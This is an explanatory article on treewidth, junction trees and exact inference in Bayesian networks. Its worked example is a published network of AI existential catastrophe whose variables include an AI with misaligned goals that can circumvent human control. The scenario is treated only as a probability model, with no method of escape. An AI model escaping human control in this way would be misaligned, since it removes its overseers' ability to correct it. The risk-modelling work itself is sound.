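# Treewidth and exact inference in Bayesian networks of AI catastrophe risk

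## Expert judgements as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, without cycles, in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the method in a 1988 book. Risk analysts have since applied it in fields where data are scarce. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites ecological damage, ship collisions and domino accidents in industrial plants as examples. Catastrophe caused by AI is an extreme case, because there are no past events from which to estimate a frequency. Its probability therefore has to come largely from experts' judgements about the separate conditions that would lead to it.

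The amount of computation needed to combine those judgements depends on how the arrows connect the variables. The standard exact method, the junction tree, sorts the variables into overlapping groups arranged as a tree. The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the largest group. Treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group in the best possible junction tree, and it is the main factor in whether computing the network's probabilities exactly is feasible.

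### Why multiplying a chain goes wrong

Suppose one expert estimates the probability that AI systems will become capable of enormous harm, a second that their goals would be misaligned (different from what their developers intended), a third that safeguards would fail, and a fourth that someone would deploy such a system. The obvious way to get one probability of catastrophe is to multiply them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a formula of this type from earlier work. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does.

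Multiplying the experts' probabilities gives the correct joint probability if each one is conditional on all the earlier events. For three events, P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B), where the bar means "given". The product can be wrong if experts estimate each event separately, or condition only on the previous one, and two of the events share a cause.

Take some numbers. A viable design for a very powerful AI exists with probability 0.65. The people installing it fail to understand the system around it with probability 0.4. If the design exists, its goals turn out misaligned with probability 0.8 when the installers lack that understanding and 0.6 when they have it. The same two figures apply to the AI's ability to escape human control. Without a viable design, neither can happen. Each danger then has probability

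0.65 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.442,

and multiplying the two gives 0.195. The correct probability that both occur is

0.65 × (0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6²) = 0.307.

Multiplying the probabilities understates the risk by more than a third. An expert could correct the calculation by stating the probability of escape given misaligned goals, which is 0.69. But to reach that figure, the expert must notice that misaligned goals imply a viable design and raise the probability of poor understanding from 0.40 to 0.47. Few people can do this in their heads for two factors, and it is harder still for ten.

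These numbers come from a network by T. D. Pilditch, who warns in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (2022) that forecasters who ignore shared causes will be overconfident. But ignoring shared causes can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on the question. In the example above, multiplying the probabilities understates the danger because the question is whether both conditions hold. Treating the conditions as independent overstates the probability that at least one holds, giving 0.69 instead of 0.58.

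Pilditch also warns about leaving causes out of an estimate. In a toy example, building an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible with probability 0.3, and someone builds it with probability 0.8 if it is feasible, so the probability that AGI is built is 0.24. Pilditch then adds a second cause, an incentive to build, with probability 0.6. If AGI is feasible, someone now builds it with probability 0.9 when there is an incentive and 0.05 when there is not, and the total falls to 0.168. The total changes because the two sets of judgements contradict each other. The detailed figures imply that someone builds a feasible AGI with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.56, so an expert who believes them should not have said 0.8. Pilditch instead reads the difference as a systematic error from omitting the incentive. Adding a cause does not in itself lower a probability, but it gives experts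 a chance to notice when an answer conflicts with their own more detailed beliefs.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) rejects adding up individual failure probabilities on similar grounds, because AI risks mostly arise from interactions between components, users and their environment. One response is to choose scenarios that mostly avoid such dependencies, as Murray and colleagues do by leaving out steps whose outcomes would send an attack down different paths. A Bayesian network instead represents the dependencies.

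### Parents, tables and the product rule

Each variable in the network has a fixed set of possible states, often just true and false. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. A variable and its parents together form a family. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which has one row of probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. A variable without parents has a single row, which gives its prior probability.

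Touzet and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack carried out with AI. Its risk has three parents: the model's capability, the attacker's resources and the target's vulnerability. If each is either high or low, the attack's table has eight rows.

The tables fix the probability of every complete state of affairs through one formula:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

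This resembles the chain above, but each factor is conditional only on its own parents. The shortcut assumes that once the states of a variable's parents are known, only its effects can give further information about it. In the worked example, misaligned goals and escape from control are independent given the design and the installers' understanding, but strongly dependent otherwise.

The assumption greatly reduces the number of probabilities an expert has to supply. Eleven true-or-false variables have 2¹¹ = 2,048 joint states, so an expert describing them without any structure would need 2,047 probabilities. Pilditch's network covers eleven variables with 73 table rows.

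### Getting the diagram and the numbers from experts

Elicitation, the process of getting these judgements from experts, has two stages. Experts first decide on the variables, their states and the arrows, and then supply the probabilities. Leaving out an arrow is as much a claim about the world as including one, and Touzet and colleagues list the diagram among the method's weaknesses because it is a strong assumption that is difficult to validate in full. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) identifies supplying the probabilities as the heavier burden.

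The conditional probability table for a binary (two-state) variable with p binary parents has 2ᵖ rows, one for each combination of the parents' states. Each row needs one judgement, since its two probabilities must sum to one. Two parents therefore require 4 judgements, five require 32 and ten require 1,024. Variables with more states need larger tables. If a variable and its four parents have three states each, the table has 81 rows and needs 162 numbers, two per row.

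*Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) gives a small example in which throat cancer depends on smoking and alcohol. Experts need to supply only four probabilities, such as the chance of cancer in someone who neither smokes nor drinks, which is manageable. The paper calls the task impossible once a variable has more than three or four parents. This is a practitioner's rule, not a measured limit, but other papers report similar difficulties. *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables* (2013) describes navigating a large table as a major obstacle and proposes software that folds parts of the table away. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013) ran into the problem of eliciting many probabilities while building a model of cancer treatment. They devised a scale marked with both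 words and numbers that let their experts make many assessments quickly.

Such tools, like formal protocols that guard against bias, make each question easier but do not reduce the number of questions. A common protocol is IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017) set out in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. For each quantity, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically instead of forcing a consensus. According to *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, they can average the experts' values or take a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' probability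 distributions.

With four answers per row, a network of 73 rows would require 292 numbers from every expert on the panel.

### Pilditch's network of AI catastrophe

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 November 2022 as an entry for the Future Fund's prize competition on AI risk. It is a good worked example because it includes every table in full. Its forecasts are out of date. In a later, amended version, Pilditch noted that several of the inputs had probably risen since, given the rapid development of GPT models.

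The network models whether a misaligned AGI will cause an existential catastrophe, which Pilditch calls an X-event. Part of its structure comes from how courts reason about guilt. The AI needs a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (escape from control) and the means (enough power). The network also includes two elements with no counterpart in a murder trial: somebody must first build the AI, and people must want it.

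| Variable | What it means when true | Parents | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFe | Building an AGI is feasible and affordable | none | 1 |
| De | A viable design exists, capable of planning and strategic awareness | none | 1 |
| Op | The AI is opaque: its users cannot recognise its dangerous features | none | 1 |
| SSu | The surrounding system is susceptible: it has "levers" that could cause an X-event | none | 1 |
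| SBl | Users are blind to how that system could go wrong | none | 1 |
| MAG | The AI has misaligned goals | SBl, De | 4 |
| CCo | The AI can circumvent human control | SBl, De | 4 |
| Po | The AI has enough power to cause an X-event | De, SSu | 4 |
| In | People have an incentive to build and deploy it | Op, MAG, CCo, Po | 16 |
| Bu | Someone successfully builds the AGI | In, BFe, De | 8 |
| AIX | A misaligned AGI causes an X-event | MAG, CCo, Bu, In, Po | 32 |

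The heading for AIX in Pilditch's post omits Po, but the table beneath it includes Po as a fifth parent. MAG, CCo and Po describe the AI that a design would produce, so they can be true even if nobody builds it, which is how they can influence the incentive to build.

The next table gives the central values for 2070. Any row of MAG, CCo, Po, Bu and AIX not shown has probability zero.

| Variable | State of its parents | Probability of being true |
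|---|---|---|
| BFe | no parents | 0.65 |
| De | no parents | 0.65 |
| Op | no parents | 0.50 |
| SSu | no parents | 0.20 |
| SBl | no parents | 0.40 |
| MAG | De, SBl | 0.80 |
| MAG | De, not SBl | 0.60 |
| CCo | De, SBl | 0.80 |
| CCo | De, not SBl | 0.60 |
| Po | De, SSu | 1.00 |
| In | Op, with any state of MAG, CCo and Po | 0.80 |
| In | not Op, MAG, CCo, with or without Po | 0.01 |
| In | not Op, MAG, not CCo, Po | 0.60 |
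| In | not Op, MAG, not CCo, not Po | 0.70 |
| In | not Op, not MAG, CCo, Po | 0.30 |
| In | not Op, not MAG, CCo, not Po | 0.70 |
| In | not Op, not MAG, not CCo, Po | 0.70 |
| In | not Op, not MAG, not CCo, not Po | 0.80 |
| Bu | BFe, De, In | 0.95 |
| Bu | BFe, De, not In | 0.50 |
| AIX | MAG, CCo, Po, Bu, In | 0.95 |
| AIX | MAG, CCo, Po, Bu, not In | 0.10 |

Of the 73 rows, 43 must be zero, because nobody can build an AGI without a viable design and an AI without power cannot destroy anything. The other 30 require a judgement. AIX has five parents and therefore 32 rows, but 30 of them are zero, so an expert has to judge only two. The incentive variable has 16 rows, and all of them require a judgement. Pilditch simplifies these with a rule. If users cannot see the dangers, the incentive is 0.8 whatever the dangers are. If they can see that the AI is both misaligned and uncontrollable,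 the incentive drops to 0.01.

The 0.65 for feasibility follows Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasts of computing power, and the values for design, for the basic incentive and for catastrophe once all conditions hold draw on Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 analysis of AI risk. The rest are largely Pilditch's own, and no panel of experts supplied any of the figures. Pilditch disclaims expertise in AI, marks the least supported numbers as placeholders and gives nearly every judgement a margin of error, which a simulation carries through to the result.

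The network's arrows deserve as much scrutiny as its numbers. There is no arrow between BFe and De, so the probability that a build is feasible and a design exists is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. But heavy investment in AI would plausibly make both more likely. If the two always occurred together, their joint probability would be 0.65, and the network's probability of catastrophe would rise by just over half, even with the experts' estimates unchanged.

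### Prior, evidence and intervention

A query is a probability to be computed from the network. The simplest is a prior probability such as P(AIX), the chance of catastrophe before anyone has observed any of the variables. In principle, one can compute it by setting AIX to true, applying the product formula to each of the 1,024 combinations of values for the other ten variables, and adding up the results.

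A query can also include evidence, which consists of variables fixed at their observed states. The probability of catastrophe given that someone has built an AGI is P(AIX, Bu) divided by P(Bu). Pilditch reports that this probability is 5.32% in 2070, compared with 1.68% without the evidence. Learning that an AGI has been built changes the probabilities of causes as well as effects. The tables allow no build without a viable design (De), so this evidence raises the probability of De from 0.65 to 1. Jackson and colleagues call reasoning from effects to causes diagnostic, and suggest using it to find which conditions could push a risk past an intolerable threshold.

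An intervention query, written with Pearl's "do" notation, concerns what would happen if someone forced a variable into a state. With the tables above, the probability that people have no incentive to build an AGI is 0.342, and the joint probability of no incentive and misaligned goals is 0.218. Observing that people have no incentive raises the probability of misaligned goals from 0.44 to 0.218 / 0.342 = 0.64, because the most likely reason is that they have seen something alarming in the design. If a government instead removes the incentive by law, that is not evidence about the design, so the probability of misaligned goals stays at 0.44.

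To compute the effect of the law, one deletes the arrows into In, drops its table from the product and sets In to false in the remaining tables. The answer is reliable only if the arrows represent causes, whereas the other two queries need only correct joint probabilities. Forcing a variable with no parents, such as Op, has the same effect as observing it, because there are no arrows to delete. Deleting arrows never increases treewidth, so if exact calculation is feasible on the original network, it is also feasible after any intervention.

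## From the causal diagram to a junction tree

Computing P(AIX) directly from the product formula means adding up 1,024 terms, and each additional two-state variable doubles that number. The junction tree avoids the full sum by working with small groups of variables. Modellers can build the tree from the diagram alone, so they can find out how large the groups will be before they ask experts for any probabilities.

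To build a junction tree, an algorithm first turns the causal diagram into an undirected graph. It then removes the variables one at a time, recording a group of variables at each removal, and connects the groups into a tree.

### Joining the parents

The moral graph is the undirected graph formed by linking every pair of variables that share a child and dropping the arrowheads. The name comes from the idea of marrying the parents.

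One reason for the extra edges is that the table for Bu (someone builds the AGI) gives a probability for every combination of In, BFe and De, so any calculation that uses it has to handle all four variables together. Joining the parents turns each variable and its parents into a clique, a set in which every pair of variables shares an edge, and every clique ends up inside at least one group of the junction tree.

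The other reason is that independent causes become dependent once their effect is known. In Pilditch's network, learning that a viable design exists (De) leaves the probability that a build is feasible (BFe) at 0.65. If nobody has built an AGI by 2070, that probability falls to 0.48. If we also know that a viable design existed, it falls to 0.31, because a missing design can no longer explain the failure to build. Without the extra edges, BFe's only neighbour would be Bu, and the graph would wrongly imply that the design has no bearing on feasibility once Bu is known.

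Pilditch's diagram has 18 arrows. Joining the parents adds 14 edges, for a total of 32.

| Child | Edges added between its parents |
|---|---|
| MAG and CCo | SBl–De |
| Po | De–SSu |
| In | Op–MAG, Op–CCo, Op–Po, MAG–CCo, MAG–Po, CCo–Po |
| Bu | In–BFe, In–De, BFe–De |
| AIX | MAG–Bu, CCo–Bu, Po–Bu |

AIX has five parents and therefore ten pairs of parents, but joining them adds only three edges. Four of the other pairs already have an arrow between them, and the remaining three are already joined as parents of In.

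### Eliminating the variables

The algorithm next removes the variables from the moral graph one at a time, in a sequence called the elimination order. Before removing a variable, it adds an edge between each pair of the variable's neighbours that don't already share one. It then records the variable and its neighbours as a group.

The new edges come from summing variables out. SSu, the susceptibility of the surrounding system, appears in two tables: its own prior and the table for Po. Multiplying the two and adding over both states of SSu leaves a table that gives Po a probability of 0.2 if a viable design exists and zero otherwise. This table no longer includes SSu, but it links De and Po, which were SSu's neighbours. In general, summing out a variable leaves a table over all its neighbours, so they have to form a clique from then on.

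In Pilditch's network, one can remove all the variables without adding any edges:

| Variable removed | Neighbours at that point | Group size | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSu | De, Po | 3 | 8 |
| SBl | De, MAG, CCo | 4 | 16 |
| BFe | De, In, Bu | 4 | 16 |
| Op | MAG, CCo, In, Po | 5 | 32 |
| AIX | MAG, CCo, Bu, In, Po | 6 | 64 |
| De | MAG, CCo, Bu, In, Po | 6 | 64 |

Removing AIX leaves six variables, De, MAG, CCo, Bu, In and Po, which form a clique. All of them except De are the parents of AIX. De is a parent of MAG, CCo, Po and Bu, and it shares the child Bu with In. After De is removed, each later removal produces a group contained in the last group in the table, so the algorithm discards it.

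The six groups need 200 table entries in total, compared with 2,048 for the full joint distribution. A poor elimination order loses much of this advantage. De has eight neighbours in the moral graph, so removing it first adds 13 edges and creates a group of nine variables with 512 entries. Even with the best later choices, the total is 608.

Some networks need extra edges whatever order the variables are removed in. If five variables form a ring, each has two neighbours that do not share an edge. Removing any variable adds an edge between its neighbours and leaves a ring of four, and removing another leaves a triangle. The added edges are called fill-in edges. Together with the original edges, they make a triangulated graph, in which every cycle of more than three variables has an edge between two variables that are not adjacent on the cycle. The algorithm keeps the maximal cliques of this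 graph, meaning those that no other clique contains.

### Connecting the groups

The last step connects the groups into a tree. A tree is valid if any variable that appears in two groups also appears in every group on the path between them. This is called the running intersection property. One way to achieve it is to count the variables shared by each pair of directly connected groups and choose the tree with the highest total.

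In Pilditch's network, all the other groups can attach to the clique of six, called the core in the table below. Each of the eleven probability tables goes to a group that contains the table's variable and all its parents.

| Group | Variables shared with the core | Probability tables assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| SSu, De, Po | De, Po | SSu, Po |
| SBl, De, MAG, CCo | De, MAG, CCo | SBl, MAG, CCo |
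| BFe, De, In, Bu | De, In, Bu | BFe, Bu |
| Op, MAG, CCo, In, Po | MAG, CCo, In, Po | Op, In |
| AIX, MAG, CCo, Bu, In, Po | MAG, CCo, Bu, In, Po | AIX |
| Core: De, MAG, CCo, Bu, In, Po | | De |

The core receives only the prior for De, a table with a single row. The core needs 64 entries to represent how the six variables depend on one another, but no expert has to fill in a table of that shape.

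The tree would violate this property if the group containing SBl were attached to the group containing AIX instead. The two groups share MAG and CCo, but the AIX group does not contain De, so the copy of De in the SBl group would be disconnected from the other copies. The calculation would then include impossible combinations in which a viable design exists in one part of the tree but not in another. The rule of maximum overlap excludes this tree because the SBl group shares three variables with the core and only two with the AIX group.

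### Two definitions of treewidth

The width of an elimination order is the size of its largest group minus one, which equals the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is removed. Treewidth is the smallest width of any order. None of the 39,916,800 possible orders of the eleven variables in Pilditch's network has a width below 5, because whichever member of the six-variable clique is removed first still has the other five as neighbours. The order above has a width of 5, so the treewidth is 5.

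The second definition does not mention elimination. A tree decomposition of a graph is a tree of groups, often called bags, that meets three conditions:

- every variable is in at least one bag;
- the two ends of every edge are together in at least one bag;
- the bags containing any one variable form a connected part of the tree.

A junction tree is a tree decomposition of the moral graph. To find a decomposition's width, one counts the variables in its largest bag and subtracts one. A graph's treewidth is the lowest width that any of its decompositions achieves.

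The two definitions always give the same number. An elimination order produces groups that form a tree decomposition, as in the example. Conversely, any tree decomposition gives an elimination order that is no wider, found by starting with a bag at the tip of the tree. If some variable appears only in that bag, all its neighbours are there too, so removing it creates a group no larger than the bag. Otherwise, the adjoining bag contains everything in the tip bag, so the tip bag can be dropped. This step is repeated until no variables remain. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, use an equivalent third definition in which treewidth is one less than the size of the largest clique, after edges are added to triangulate the graph in the way that keeps that clique as small as possible.

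Subtracting one is a convention that gives trees a treewidth of 1. Other simple graphs have the following values:

| Graph | Treewidth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | There is always a variable with only one neighbour to remove next |
| Cycle | 2 | Each removal joins two neighbours and leaves a shorter cycle, down to a triangle |
| n-by-n grid, n at least 2 | n | Removing variables row by row never meets more than n neighbours, and no order does better |
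| Clique of n variables | n − 1 | The first variable removed has all the others as neighbours |

These values apply to the moral graph, not the original diagram. In the moral graph, a variable and its p parents form a clique of p + 1 variables, so the treewidth is at least p. If the diagram has no cycles even ignoring the direction of the arrows, the treewidth equals the largest number of parents, so it is 1 only if no variable has more than one parent.

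A diagram's treewidth can be higher than the largest number of parents any variable has. In Pilditch's diagram both are 5, since AIX has five parents. If the arrow from In to AIX were deleted, no variable would have more than four parents, but the treewidth would still be 5. The six-variable clique would keep all its edges, because other arrows and shared children also account for In's edges.

Few edges do not guarantee a small treewidth. In a 10-by-10 grid, no variable has more than four neighbours, but the treewidth is 10. Becker and Geiger (2013), in *A sufficiently fast algorithm for finding close to optimal junction trees*, make a related point about the common remark that "inference is easy in sparse graphs". A graph whose largest group has k variables can have at most k edges per variable, so a small treewidth implies a sparse graph, but a sparse graph does not imply a small treewidth.

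Treewidth also doesn't depend on how many states each variable has. Three variables with ten states each need a table of 1,000 entries, while nine two-state variables need 512. Becker and Geiger therefore define a weighted version, in which each variable counts as the base-2 logarithm of its number of states. All of Pilditch's variables have two states, so the weighted and unweighted versions give the same result.

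### Searching for the best order

Stefan Arnborg, Derek Corneil and Andrzej Proskurowski proved in 1987 that deciding whether a graph has treewidth at most k is NP-complete when k is part of the input. Finding the best elimination order is therefore NP-hard. A method that found it quickly for every graph could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

Computing treewidth is just as hard for moral graphs. Any undirected graph can be turned into a Bayesian network by replacing each edge with a new variable whose parents are the two ends of the edge. Moralising the network restores the original edges, and the treewidth is unchanged as long as the original graph contains a cycle. For planar graphs, which can be drawn without edges crossing, *Treedepth is NP-Hard on Planar Graphs of Maximum Degree 3* (2026) lists the difficulty of computing treewidth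 as an open problem. A fast algorithm for planar graphs would not help with Pilditch's network, which has a variable with four or more parents and therefore a non-planar moral graph.

Software usually chooses the order with a heuristic, a quick rule that tends to give good orders but doesn't guarantee the best one. The min-fill heuristic removes whichever variable requires the fewest new edges, then recounts and repeats. In Pilditch's network, it starts with SSu, SBl, BFe, Op or AIX, which all require none, while De requires 13. Other variables, including De, can later tie with those that remain of the five, but how ties are broken doesn't affect the width. The moral graph is already triangulated and stays so as variables are removed, so at least one variable always requires no new edges. Min-fill therefore never adds an edge and reaches the optimal width.

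Removing a variable whose neighbours already form a clique is always safe, because the variable and its neighbours would have to share a group in any junction tree. Becker and Geiger remove all such variables before running their own algorithm. When none are left, min-fill's choice is no longer guaranteed to be safe. An older rule, which they attribute to a 1974 paper by Rose, removes the variable with the fewest neighbours. The two rules can disagree. For example, min-fill removes a variable with five neighbours that already form a clique before one with two neighbours that do not share an edge. Both rules consider only the current step, and Becker and Geiger warn that a mistake by the fewest-neighbours rule at the first step can leave the result far from the optimum.

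For a network the size of Pilditch's, a program can find the best elimination order exactly. A variable's neighbours when it is removed depend on which variables were removed before it, but not on the order of those removals. The program can therefore work through the 2,048 possible sets of removed variables, from smallest to largest, instead of the 39.9 million orders. Larger graphs need better methods. In 1997 Kirill Shoikhet and Dan Geiger presented an algorithm that found optimal triangulations for graphs of up to 100 variables with treewidth up to 11.

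Other exact algorithms rely on the treewidth, k, being small, which it may be even when the number of variables, n, is large. According to *On the Complexity of the Circuit Width Problem* (2026), an algorithm Hans Bodlaender published in 1996 takes time proportional to n multiplied by 2 raised to a power that grows as k³. *An Improved Parameterized Algorithm for Treewidth* (2022) reduces k³ to k² but replaces n with n⁴. *Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT* (Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh, July 2026) gives an exact algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the graph plus, instead of times, an amount that depends only on k.

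These results matter more for theory than for everyday use. *Fast and Practical Single-Exponential Algorithms for Branchwidth* (2026) notes that running time grows so steeply with k that people often prefer algorithms that take time exponential in n.

### What approximation algorithms guarantee

An approximation algorithm comes with a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. Becker and Geiger's algorithm looks for a small set of variables whose removal splits the graph into two or three separate parts, then does the same to each part. The largest group of variables in the resulting junction tree is at most 3.66 times as large as necessary, and the running time grows exponentially with the smallest size that group could have.

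Tuukka Korhonen improved on this in 2021. Given a graph and a number k, Korhonen's algorithm either finds a tree decomposition of width at most 2k + 1 or shows that the treewidth is more than k. *On the Complexity of the Circuit Width Problem* gives its running time as linear in n and exponential in k.

A factor of two in width makes a large difference, because doubling the number of variables in a group squares the size of its table. If the treewidth is 20 and every variable has two states, the largest table in the best junction tree has about 2 million entries. In a tree at the limit of Korhonen's guarantee, it has about 4 trillion. The guarantee is no use for Pilditch's network, because it only limits the width to 11, and putting all eleven variables into a single group gives a width of 10.

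Algorithms that run in polynomial time whatever the treewidth have weaker guarantees. In *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound*, Bonnet (2024) reports that their best known approximation factor is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the treewidth, and proves that approximating treewidth even to within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard. *Inapproximability of Treewidth, One-Shot Pebbling, and Related Layout Problems* (2011) gives a stronger but conditional result, showing that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant factor if the Small Set Expansion Conjecture, an assumption about the hardness of another graph problem, is correct.

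Bonnet's paper also showed that computing treewidth exactly takes time exponential in n if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, requires exponential time. This lower bound no longer applies. OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic (2026) published another the next day in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Anthropic's refutation was found by its Claude model and formalised in the proof language Lean. The NP-hardness results still stand because they do not depend on the hypothesis.

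The refutation has not made junction trees easier to find. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Testing whether a poor width is the network's fault

If a heuristic returns a width of 25, either the network's treewidth really is 25 or the heuristic chose a bad elimination order. In the first case the modellers have to change the diagram or give up exact inference, while in the second they only need a better search. A lower bound on the treewidth can distinguish the two cases. If the bound is also 25, no other order can give a smaller width.

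The treewidth is at least the size of any clique in the moral graph minus one. Each node forms a clique with its parents, so the largest such family gives a lower bound. In Pilditch's network, AIX and its five parents form a clique of six, so the treewidth is at least 5. Min-fill finds an elimination order of width 5, so the treewidth is exactly 5.

Networks without large families need another lower bound on treewidth. If every variable in a graph has at least d neighbours, the treewidth is at least d, because removing the first variable creates a group of at least d + 1 variables. This bound is often weak. In a 3-by-3 grid, the bound is only 2 because each corner has two neighbours, but the treewidth is 3.

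Contracting edges can strengthen the lower bound. This merges the two ends of an edge into a single variable that keeps the neighbours of both. Neither contracting edges nor deleting variables can increase treewidth, so a lower bound for the reduced graph also holds for the original. In the 3-by-3 grid, merging each corner into an adjacent side variable leaves the centre and a ring of four variables around it. Each variable in the ring now has three neighbours and the centre has four, so the bound rises to 3, the true value. Vibhav Gogate and Rina Dechter's 2004 search algorithm used bounds of this type. It repeatedly merged a variable with the fewest neighbours into one of those neighbours and kept the highest bound found.

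Becker and Geiger's algorithm produces a lower bound on the largest group size as it runs. It tries to build a junction tree for a target group size, starting at 1 and raising the target after each failure. A failure proves that every junction tree has a group larger than the target. If the algorithm fails at 5 and succeeds at 6 with a largest group of 10, every junction tree has a group of at least 6 variables, so the algorithm's largest group is at most 10/6 times the optimal size.

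That was the worst case in tests on Medianus I, a graph from a medical application with 43 variables and 110 edges. The algorithm ran 100 times, each time with random numbers of states between 3 and 21 for the variables. In 6 runs the bound proved that the largest group had as few variables as possible, and in another 14 it had at most one too many. In most of the others the possible excess was two or three variables, though the cause may be a bound that is too low rather than a poor tree.

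They also compared the results with an improved greedy heuristic that repeatedly removes the variable whose group has the smallest table. Their algorithm's largest table was smaller in 75 runs, equal in 16 and larger in 9. In those 75 runs, the heuristic's largest table was typically about one and a half times as big as their algorithm's, and about five times as big in the most extreme run. Becker and Geiger suggest running both and keeping the better tree.

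## Answering a query and counting its cost

Once modellers have a junction tree, they can compute probabilities by passing small tables, called messages, between neighbouring groups. Messages travel inward to one chosen group, the root, and then outward again. After both passes, each group's table holds the joint probabilities of its variables, and adding up entries gives the probability of any one of them. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988) introduced this method for Bayesian networks of any shape in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*. Pearl's earlier version worked directly only on networks with no loops when one ignores the direction of the arrows.

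### The inward pass

The algorithm first multiplies together the probability tables assigned to each group. To send a message towards the root, it sums out every variable that the next group does not contain and multiplies the result into that group's table. A group can send its message only after receiving one from every neighbour farther out. In Pilditch's network, the core of six variables (De, MAG, CCo, Bu, In and Po) is a convenient root because the other five groups all adjoin it, so their messages can be sent in any order.

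One group contains SBl, the users' blindness to how the surrounding system could go wrong. Multiplying the tables for SBl, MAG (misaligned goals) and CCo (escape from control) gives a table of 16 entries. The core does not contain SBl, so the algorithm adds each pair of entries that differ only in SBl, leaving a message of eight entries. The entry for a viable design that is both misaligned and able to escape is 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.472.

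A program computes every entry of every message. Computing the probability of catastrophe by hand takes much less work, because the tables give catastrophe zero probability unless De, MAG, CCo, Po and Bu are all true. This leaves only two entries to compute in each message, one for when there is an incentive to build (In) and one for when there isn't.

| Group sending the message | Variable summed out | Entry with In true | Entry with In false |
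|---|---|---|---|
| SSu, De, Po | SSu | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SBl, De, MAG, CCo | SBl | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| BFe, De, In, Bu | BFe | 0.65 × 0.95 = 0.6175 | 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.325 |
| Op, MAG, CCo, In, Po | Op | 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.405 | 0.595 |
| AIX, MAG, CCo, Bu, In, Po | AIX | 0.95 + 0.05 = 1 | 0.10 + 0.90 = 1 |

The core's own table is the prior for De, which is 0.65. Multiplying it by the five messages gives two entries of the core's table:

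with an incentive: 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.6175 × 0.405 × 1 = 0.015345

without an incentive: 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.325 × 0.595 × 1 = 0.011865

These are the probabilities that someone builds a misaligned, uncontrollable and powerful AGI, with and without a general incentive to do so. The core's 64 entries, 30 of them zero, now form the complete joint distribution of its six variables. The entries in which Bu is true add up to 32.2%, the probability that someone builds an AGI by 2070.

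### The outward pass

The core's table now reflects the whole network, but each outer group still has only its own table. The outward pass sends each outer group the core's table, summed down to the variables the two share. The core's table already includes the message the outer group sent earlier, so the algorithm divides by that message to avoid counting it twice.

For the SBl group, the core's entry for De, MAG and CCo all true is 0.65 × 0.472 = 0.3068. Dividing by the earlier message, 0.472, leaves 0.65. Multiplying the group's two entries, 0.256 with SBl true and 0.216 with SBl false, by 0.65 gives 0.1664 and 0.1404. These add up to 0.3068, so the two groups agree on the variables they share.

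The AIX group sent a message made up entirely of ones, so the division changes nothing there. Multiplying the core's two entries by the probabilities of catastrophe from the AIX table gives

P(AIX) = 0.95 × 0.015345 + 0.10 × 0.011865 = 0.01576,

or 1.58%. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* reports 1.68%, an average over 10,000 runs with inputs drawn at random around these central values.

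The answer is exact only in the sense that the arithmetic adds no error to the inputs. When Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter presented their method to the Royal Statistical Society, the statistician Frank Critchley warned that unreliable inputs could produce outputs that look precise. "What naive user is going to argue when 0.78653 flashes up?" he asked in the published *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* (1988).

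### What multiplying the separate probabilities gives

The marginal probabilities are 0.442 for misaligned goals, 0.442 for escape from control, 0.13 for sufficient power and 0.322 for a successful build. The incentive has a marginal probability of 0.658, which makes the average chance of catastrophe, once the other four conditions hold, 0.658 × 0.95 + 0.342 × 0.10 = 0.659. Someone who treated all these as independent would calculate

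0.442 × 0.442 × 0.13 × 0.322 × 0.659 = 0.0054.

That is 0.54%, about a third of the exact answer. Most of the error comes from repeating the factor for a viable design, 0.65. Misalignment, escape, power and a successful build each require a viable design, so the product includes that factor four times instead of once. The three extra factors alone would make the result 3.6 times too small.

The incentive offsets part of this error. Its marginal probability is 0.658, but it falls to 0.405 when the AI is misaligned, uncontrollable and powerful, because some people would recognise the danger. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance that the AI is built and the chance that it is deployed in those cases.

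### Observing a build and forcing one

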